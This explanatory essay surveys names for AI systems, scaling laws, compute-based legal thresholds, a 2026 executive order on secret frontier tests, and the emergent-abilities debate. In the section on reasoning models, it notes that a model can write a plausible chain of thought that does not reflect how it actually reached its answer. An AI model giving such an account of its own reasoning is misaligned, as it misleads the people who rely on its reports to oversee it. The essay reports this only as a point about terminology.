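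Bommasani and Liang tried to settle this by choosing "foundation" over "foundational". They explained that "foundational" implied that the models supplied fundamental principles, whereas a foundation can be shaky. The distinction was too subtle to last. Davis used "foundational" in his objection, and three years later *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) complained that people could call any model "foundational" if its training data seemed large to them.

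#### Whittaker: a new name for an old target

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Tech Brew that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name", which she considered an attempt at erasure. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, though Google said she had resigned. Whittaker argued that people who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history.

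Her complaint was inaccurate about what the terms refer to, because foundation models include image models that nobody called LLMs. Tech Brew had to correct an article that implied the two classes were the same. But most of the prominent examples in 2021 were language models, so her worry was reasonable. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged that history and criticism might be "lessened or even erased". They thought people should mention the earlier criticism wherever it applied, and they argued that "foundation" made that criticism more serious, since a flaw matters more when many products rest on it.

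The erasure did not happen, mainly because the old name survived. "LLM" is now one of the most familiar terms in the field, and anyone who looks up the term can find the dispute over Gebru. Whittaker's concern fits the definition's later history better. Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?*, a glossary entry from the institute that houses the center, emphasises billions of parameters and a single base for many applications. It omits shakiness and incompleteness, the parts of the metaphor that served as a warning.

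#### How far the name spread

The term "foundation model" remained in use after the argument over it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* described it as having spread through the research community "to a point of saturation", and *Foundation models*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, adopts it and credits Stanford. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "dual-use foundation model". European law uses "general-purpose AI model", which is close to a name Stanford had rejected. The term's adoption shows that people found it useful, but not whether Malik and Davis were right about the models.

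The name "foundation model" has two remaining weaknesses. It fits a base model better than the products most people use. Liang described ChatGPT as a whole stack with the foundation model as only the bottom layer, so the industry's best-known product is not a foundation model. The definition also has no lower limit on size. Google pretrained BERT, one of Stanford's first examples, on a collection of about 3.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used ten thousand times as many for its larger V4 model.

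### "Reasoning model"

OpenAI made the term "reasoning model" common in September 2024, when it used the term to present its o1 models. It had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a chain of thought before answering. The name implies both that a model was trained this way and that it can reason, and only the first is easy to check. People disagree about whether the intermediate steps amount to reasoning, and a model can write a plausible chain that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

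The boundary has also become less clear. By 2022 researchers had found that GPT-3 solved many more arithmetic word problems when they told it to think step by step. Strict use of "reasoning model" excludes GPT-3 because nobody had trained it specially for that. Several companies now sell models that let users turn the thinking up, down or off, and they still call such a model a "reasoning model" when the thinking is off and it answers immediately. The term describes a way of running a model at least as well as it describes a kind of model, and "with reasoning on" is often more exact.

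### "Agent"

AI researchers used "agent" for decades before anyone applied it to a language model. In the usual textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so a robot is one and even a thermostat can count. The cognitive science passage that Malik quoted in 2021 uses the word in this broad sense, for something that develops intelligence by interacting with its environment.

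Companies now use "agent" more narrowly, for a model with scaffolding that pursues a goal through many steps. The distinction is useful because such a system can delete a file or send a payment, while a plain chatbot can only recommend it. But the term describes the whole system rather than the model. The same weights can run in a chat window or a coding agent, so "this model is an agent" is incomplete unless the speaker says which tools it has.

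Some definitions of "agent" require that a system run with little human oversight. These exclude a coding tool that a programmer has set to ask permission before every command, even though it goes through the same cycle of request, result and next request as an agent does. If the programmer changes that one setting, the tool qualifies. In everyday English, an agent is also someone who acts for another person and answers to them, as an estate agent does. The computing term doesn't imply this loyalty, but a newcomer may assume it does.

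### "Prosaic" AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), introduced the name "prosaic AGI", which refers to what the systems lack. In November 2016 he used it for an artificial general intelligence that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought known learning methods might produce it with enough computation, and put the chance that people would build it at more than 10 percent.

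Christiano needed the name for an argument about research priorities. If AGI might come from familiar methods, researchers could immediately start studying how to control it, rather than waste time waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence, because they could already write down roughly what its code would look like. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that making such a system safe was probably infeasible and that people would have to understand intelligence much better first. Christiano thought nobody had strong evidence that it was infeasible, and that if it was, people should find out early.

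"Prosaic AI" suited that debate, but it works less well as a general name. Taken strictly, it excludes GPT-3 and every other model that falls short of AGI. Taken loosely, it covers whatever engineers build by standard methods, including a 1990s handwriting reader. To apply the label, people also have to agree on what counts as a new idea. One researcher may regard training on chains of thought as a real advance in how machines think, while another may regard it as reinforcement learning applied to text. To readers outside alignment research, "prosaic" mostly suggests dullness.

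### Which names people use now

No single name has become standard. *What Are Generative AI, Large Language Models, and Foundation Models?*, a 2023 explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that people often used the three terms interchangeably. Alex Ratner of Snorkel AI made the same point when he interviewed Liang, and added that some people just said "ChatGPT".

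More recent documents suggest that each community has its own habit. *LLMs4All* uses "LLM" even for models trained on "increasingly other modalities", meaning kinds of data besides text. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses "GPAI/foundation models" as an umbrella term that also covers generative and frontier models. The 2026 paper on medical images puts both "generative AI" and "foundation models" in its title. Programmers favour "coding agents", and Willison filed one quotation from Karpathy in February 2026 under "generative-ai", "llms" and "coding-agents". These individual examples show that the names coexist, but not which is most common.

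The table sets each name beside the cases that fit it badly.

| Name | Feature it uses | Wrongly leaves out | Wrongly lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Size and kind of data | An image generator that uses diffusion | Google's n-gram tables of 2007 |
| Autoregressive Transformer (Karpathy's suggestion) | Method | An image generator that uses diffusion | A Transformer trained only on molecules |
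| Generative AI | Output | CLIP, which scores captions | A spam filter that models word frequencies |
| Foundation model | Role | ChatGPT, as a finished product | BERT, tiny by present standards |
| Reasoning model | Method and ability | GPT-3 told to think step by step | A model with its thinking switched off |
| Agent | Role and ability | A coding tool that asks permission at every step | A thermostat |
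| Prosaic AI | Method, by the absence of new ideas | GPT-3, if the term requires AGI | A handwriting reader from the 1990s |

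## If progress comes from scaling, which names last?

Most of these names fit some present systems badly and may fit the next generation worse. How quickly a name goes out of date depends on what changes between generations. If engineers keep replacing their methods, names that describe methods will go out of date fastest. If they keep the same method and apply more computation to it, names that describe size, task or ability are more likely to. Many measurements support the well-known argument for the second possibility, though recent models fit it less neatly than older ones did.

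### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. During a typical project, a researcher's computers hardly change, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. A few years later, much more computation is available, and a simpler program that can use it does better.

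Sutton took his examples from games and perception. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to find edges or simple solid shapes, but later replaced these methods with networks that learn what to look for.

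Sutton thought two methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, could use any amount of computation. He found the lesson bitter because the winning approach was never the one that made researchers feel they had understood something.

Sutton's four examples suggest a pattern but don't establish a law, and he did not look for cases in which human knowledge won. The winning methods also contain some human ideas, such as convolution, which means applying the same small filter at every position in a picture. Sutton acknowledged that vision networks use it. His claim is best taken as a comparison over a decade or two, in which methods with a little built-in knowledge and a lot of computation have tended to beat methods with a lot of built-in knowledge and a little computation.

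### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, defends a bolder claim than Sutton's. It presents intelligence as the result of applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience on a very large scale. On this view, existing kinds of network will keep getting more intelligent as people can afford to make them bigger. Sutton had claimed only that general methods beat specialised ones, which could be true even if every general method so far stopped well short of human ability.

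Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but OpenAI had trained it in much the same way, using a design from 2018. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarising. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training, and people used it this way for arithmetic, translation and anagrams. Gwern admitted that he had expected the gains to tail off at about 100 billion parameters, but they continued in GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

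He also noticed that the standard tests of the time barely measured what he found most striking about the model. He asked how anyone could predict which abilities would come next, but had no answer. The scaling hypothesis implies that larger models will be more capable, and GPT-3 was good evidence that the next increase in scale would bring further gains, but one model could not show that scaling would lead to human-level intelligence.

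### Scaling laws

The measurements behind Gwern's optimism came from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. The network's shape hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. When they chose the model size that made the best use of each computing budget, the loss followed a power law:

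L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the training compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token would rise from about 5 percent to about 7 percent. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million times as much compute.

Nobody can read off from an 11 percent cut which tasks have become possible. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and a model can lower it by getting slightly better at guessing commas and surnames or by learning to add. Both improvements go into the same average. (Whether abilities then appear suddenly is a separate dispute.)

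Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the relationship a more informative form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term and adding data only the third, so a developer who does just one soon gains very little.

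Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of the added computation on size. With ten times the computation, their rule made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits that advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so measurements taken partway through a run underestimated how well shorter training could work. Many of their models were also very small.

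To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same budget that DeepMind had spent on an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The formula shows what that trade achieved. With constants that other researchers later corrected (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658), the predicted losses are:

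Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens): 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996

Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens): 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Gopher's third term was high because it was trained on too little data. Chinchilla's second term was slightly higher than Gopher's, but its third term was lower by a larger amount. The predicted losses differ by only 1.3 percent, which would hardly suggest the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent there, more than seven points above Gopher.

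The floor, E, also affects how much ten times the computation reduces the loss. If a developer spread the increase equally between Chinchilla's parameters and data, the two penalties together would fall by about a third, but the total loss would fall by less than 3 percent. The simpler curve gives a fall of 11 percent, partly because it has no floor.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) published the corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results by measuring the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula did not fit those results. The formula's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected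 one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

The practical advice survived, but "law" is a strong word for a curve that people are still adjusting. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how hard it is to settle on one fit. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicts the results of larger runs better than Chinchilla's in most of the paper's comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different conditions give different slopes.

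### What scaling does to names

If progress comes mainly from applying more computation to general methods, names based on a task or a kind of data will be the first to become inaccurate. A speech recogniser of the 1970s only ever recognised speech, so its name stayed accurate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but within weeks people were using it to write poems and JavaScript tutorials that worked. A name taken from one of those uses would not have described the others. "Language model" has lasted longer because so many tasks can be done with text, but it fits less well each time developers add another kind of data. It may still survive as a familiar label that isn't very informative, as "pencil lead" has.

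"Large" goes out of date even while the task stays the same. In May 2020 GPT-3 was the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten. Two years later Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that its scale was "merely entry-stakes". Size also doesn't reliably rank models from the same year by performance. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with models of 175, 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, and Chinchilla performed best although it was the smallest.

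The term "frontier" is meant to cover different systems at different times. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) quotes US intelligence guidance that applies the term to general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public tests or similar assessments. This definition doesn't have to change as systems improve, just as the meaning of "the tallest building in the world" doesn't change when a taller one goes up.

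A model keeps its abilities when it is no longer at the frontier. If a frontier model can find security holes in banking software, it can still find them a year later, when several better models exist. By then, many more people may be able to do the same. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that abilities which first appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A rule for frontier models in this sense would therefore stop covering models with a dangerous ability at about the time that ability became common.

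If progress comes from scaling, names for the method should last longest, because the method stays the same. "Neural network" and "deep learning" fit GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors equally well, so they don't help someone who wants to know what a new system can do. More exact method names may fail sooner. If a better network design replaced the Transformer, "learning system" would still fit new systems but "autoregressive Transformer" would not. The "learning system" part of "large-scale learning system" is therefore safe, though "large-scale" is as relative as "large".

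Names that describe ability are the most informative, but they need updating most often. GPT-3 looked general-purpose compared with a translation program, but it looks narrow compared with an agent that can use a browser and write software. If systems improve gradually, one will eventually pass any threshold people set for a name. People can then apply the name to systems far above the threshold, or raise it. The US telecoms regulator set the minimum download speed for "broadband" at 25 megabits a second in 2015 and raised it to 100 in 2024. This worked tolerably well because an official body could make the change and speed has a standard unit. There is no agreed unit for general ability, so each redefinition of "general-purpose" or "reasoning" starts a new argument.

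### How far computation explains progress

Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are a good example of his lesson. *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview with him, opens with a section headed "Are LLMs a dead end?" About a week later, Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) set out the sceptical case as he had come to understand it, which is that LLMs use computation inefficiently, depend on human data that cannot grow as computation does, lack a true model of the world, and do not keep learning while people use them. Patel agreed with some of this but regarded imitating human text and learning from experience as complementary.

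The 2019 essay gives some support to each of them. Sutton ended it by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model pretrained on the web contains many human discoveries, but a general learning method extracted them and nobody typed them in as rules. The essay also praises speech recognisers for learning from huge training sets. Whether LLMs follow the lesson depends on whether "human knowledge" means knowledge that programmers build in or knowledge from any human source.

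The worry about data is easier to quantify. If Chinchilla's data had stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens while its parameters grew without limit, the second term of the formula would have approached zero and the third would have stayed at 0.0752, so the loss could never have fallen below about 1.89. More computation cannot lower that minimum without more text or another source of experience. Reinforcement learning is one such source, because the model learns from its own attempts, which no person has to write.

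Better methods have also contributed, though they are hard to separate from computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of computation because its developers had worked out how to use it better. They also found that a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters gave lower losses than the one used for Gopher. Both changes could be called refinements of scaling or inventions, but neither improvement came from a larger computer.

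The version numbers in the GPT series were once a rough guide to size. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. But in September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, so the higher number probably did not mean a bigger training run.

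This does not mean pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much models usually improve with more compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. Developers were building smaller models because they could get the same improvement for less money from other stages of training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

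According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose to scale up post-training instead. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release a year later. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total computation than developing GPT-4.5.

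Sutton's general claim holds up fairly well, since companies kept buying more computation and finding ways to use it, but the narrower assumption that a more capable model must have had a larger training run does not. A name based on the size of the training run can mislead people about a model's ability even in the year a company applies it.

### Laws that count operations

Several laws rely on that number anyway. The European Union's thresholds are 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those that may pose systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report models above the same threshold to the government.

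The rule C ≈ 6ND is enough to place most models. For GPT-3 it gives:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and the roughly 15 trillion training tokens that Meta reported, it gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

GPT-3 would be a general-purpose model under the European test. The Llama model would be too, and it also exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but it would need nearly three times as much training compute to reach California's threshold.

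| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | European thresholds passed | "Frontier" in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | No |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3, largest version (2024) | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 | No |

California's law defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computation, 10^26 operations, rather than by its rank among the models of its time. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 by any ordinary use of the word, yet it used about a three-hundredth of that amount. As budgets grow, more models will pass the threshold, and most of them will be ordinary for their time. They will still count as frontier models under the law unless somebody changes the figure. Meanwhile, better methods will let developers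 get the abilities of today's largest models with fewer operations, so models below the threshold will have those abilities too.

Training compute leaves out some things that affect ability, such as the computation used to run a model. A reasoning system's training compute stays the same however long it runs on a problem.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, causes a different problem. It often takes less computation than learning the same skills from raw text. Suppose the small model has 8 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens that the large one wrote. The rule gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the lowest European threshold, although the small model's skills may depend on a training run a thousand times larger. A regulator can count some of the large model's computation too, but then has to decide how much to assign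 to each of the many small models that people may train from it.

Outsiders also have trouble applying the test, because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model. Epoch AI could only estimate the figure for GPT-5. A journalist who wants to know whether a new model is legally a frontier model may have to rely on what the developer says.

Thresholds still have the advantage that a company can work out how much computation a training run will take before it begins, and so know in advance which duties will apply. Tests of ability require a model that already exists. The thresholds are also high enough that a university group or small company can usually tell immediately that they do not apply. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a poor definition of a frontier model, because two models can have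 equal totals and quite different abilities, as Gopher and Chinchilla did.

### A secret test for "frontier"

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, took the opposite approach in June 2026 and contains no FLOP figure. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to do advanced cyber tasks, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence.

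This definition is based on a narrow set of abilities. Under the order's wording, a small model that is excellent at breaking into computers could qualify, while a huge one that can do everything else might not. The definition avoids most of the faults of counting operations, because tests can still detect a skill acquired through distillation, and testers can let a model think for as long as they like. The order also requires agencies to maintain the tests, so officials can change the threshold as models improve.

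"Frontier" now has three meanings in American government documents. In California's law it refers to the size of a training run, in the intelligence guidance to a model's standing on public tests, and in the June order to its score on secret tests. In practice, the order may follow the ordinary meaning more closely than its wording does. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a model's rank still matters under the order, because it helps determine which models are tested.

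The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who knew them could work out which attacks the government can detect. But the threshold is also secret, and she points out that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot learn what it is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the voluntary approach but objected to the vagueness about which models qualify. He told the Associated Press that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was quarrelling with (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

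The secrecy continued over the summer. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not disclose its details to Semafor's readers or plan to publish them. In late August, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early September, federal agencies had been sued over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

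Developers inside the programme can still use the name, because they may ask whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Everyone else can read the legal definition but cannot check how it is applied, so two outside experts who disagree about whether a certain model is a covered frontier model cannot settle it between them.

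In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a compromise taken from export controls. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public threshold of computation or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and secret tests for the review itself. Although a public threshold based on computation would bring back the problems with distillation and thinking time, and officials would have to revise it often, companies could look it up.

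## Does "emergent abilities" describe the models or the way they are measured?

Names based on ability need updating whenever systems learn to do something new, so it matters how well people can predict new abilities. Since 2022 many researchers have used "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear without warning as models get larger. If the abilities do appear that way, testing today's models reveals little about what larger ones will do. But the apparent jumps may come partly from how researchers score the tests, in which case a different scoring method would have given them warning.

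### From physics to language models

The word "emergence" came to AI from the study of complex systems. Researchers usually trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. The idea is roughly that a large collection of simple parts can have properties that no single part has. Pressure, for example, is a property of a tank of water but not of a single molecule.

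In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues reported that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise sharply. They compared this to the weather, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 percent, and the 175-billion version got 80 percent. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent, every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full 280-billion version scored 60 percent. The increase was smaller for Google's program-writing models, where the share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from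 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They started from a general definition rooted in Anderson's essay: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They narrowed this for language models, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

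An ability can meet the definition of "emergent", absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, even if the improvement that produces it is gradual and predictable. Similarly, a child who cannot reach a shelf at five may reach it at eight, and because growth is gradual and easy to measure, a parent with a height chart could have predicted roughly when.

Wei and colleagues listed about twenty abilities with the scale at which each appeared. They listed three-digit addition and subtraction as appearing in the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By Ganguli's figures that version still got 92 percent of additions wrong, so the listed scale marks where the score starts to rise, not where the model becomes competent. The list also includes Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank"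 in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the scales on the list are not fixed properties of the abilities. In one experiment, training on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. The term caught on anyway, and researchers have cited Wei and colleagues' paper more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences.

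### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues also noticed that many tests give credit only if the whole answer matches, which could make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this their central argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which won an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

Suppose a model has the same probability p of getting each token of an answer right, and that the tokens are independent. The chance of getting all L tokens right is then p^L, and the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

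| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress more than later progress. On a ten-token answer, a model with 0.50 accuracy per token gets five tokens wrong on average and the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. Raising per-token accuracy to 0.80 removes three of the five mistakes but raises the score only from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. A further increase to 0.95 removes only 1.5 more mistakes on average but adds 49 points to the score.

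A short test makes this worse. If a model gets one answer in a thousand right, it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. With 10,000 questions, they would expect about ten correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false and that a further step in their derivation is a crude approximation. A model that gets one digit of a sum wrong is probably more likely to get the next one wrong too. The formula is still good enough to explain Ganguli's addition example. If each answer consists of three independent digits, GPT-3's scores of under 1 percent, 8 percent and 80 percent imply that it got each digit right under 22 percent, about 43 percent and about 93 percent of the time. That is still a large improvement, but the ability no longer seems to appear from nothing. The last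 step also covers a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, and a gradual rise can look sudden on a chart with so few points.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size when they required the whole answer to be right, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance at getting the whole answer right.

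"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics had produced abilities that Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", had labelled emergent, and two of the four accounted for more than 92 percent of those abilities. One of these two gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores zero, then gets full marks at 0.51. The 92 percent figure would be stronger evidence if it came with a count of how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics, since commonly used metrics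 will account for many of the cases whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The experiment shows that the choice of score can produce a jump, but not that it produced all the published ones.

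"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper also warns that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, score and model family that a few would show a jump by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures it gives (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

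### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the critique did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One objection is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing, including for policy questions.

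According to this objection, the model may have improved gradually, but its usefulness did not. The strict score is the right one for a customer to watch, and the smooth score is the right one for a forecaster. But a smooth score doesn't always make a forecast possible. Wei and colleagues had found that small models' loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks was already improving while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise.

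A stronger objection is that some scores stay flat and then rise even without all-or-nothing marking. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent. Models with the same loss performed similarly, regardless of size.

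Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount, and found the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. This score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argued that this need not reflect any knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each one a probability of 0.25 scores:

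(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

If it instead puts all its confidence in an option chosen at random, it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. It can therefore halve its score by learning to be less confident, without learning any answers. This could have happened with LaMDA, though Du's experiments do not show that it did.

The pattern that remains is less abrupt than the original reports suggested. In Du's experiments, performance is flat and then climbs gradually. Snell and colleagues found similar flat stretches on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks. These stretches still make forecasting difficult, because a trend line fitted to one predicts no improvement.

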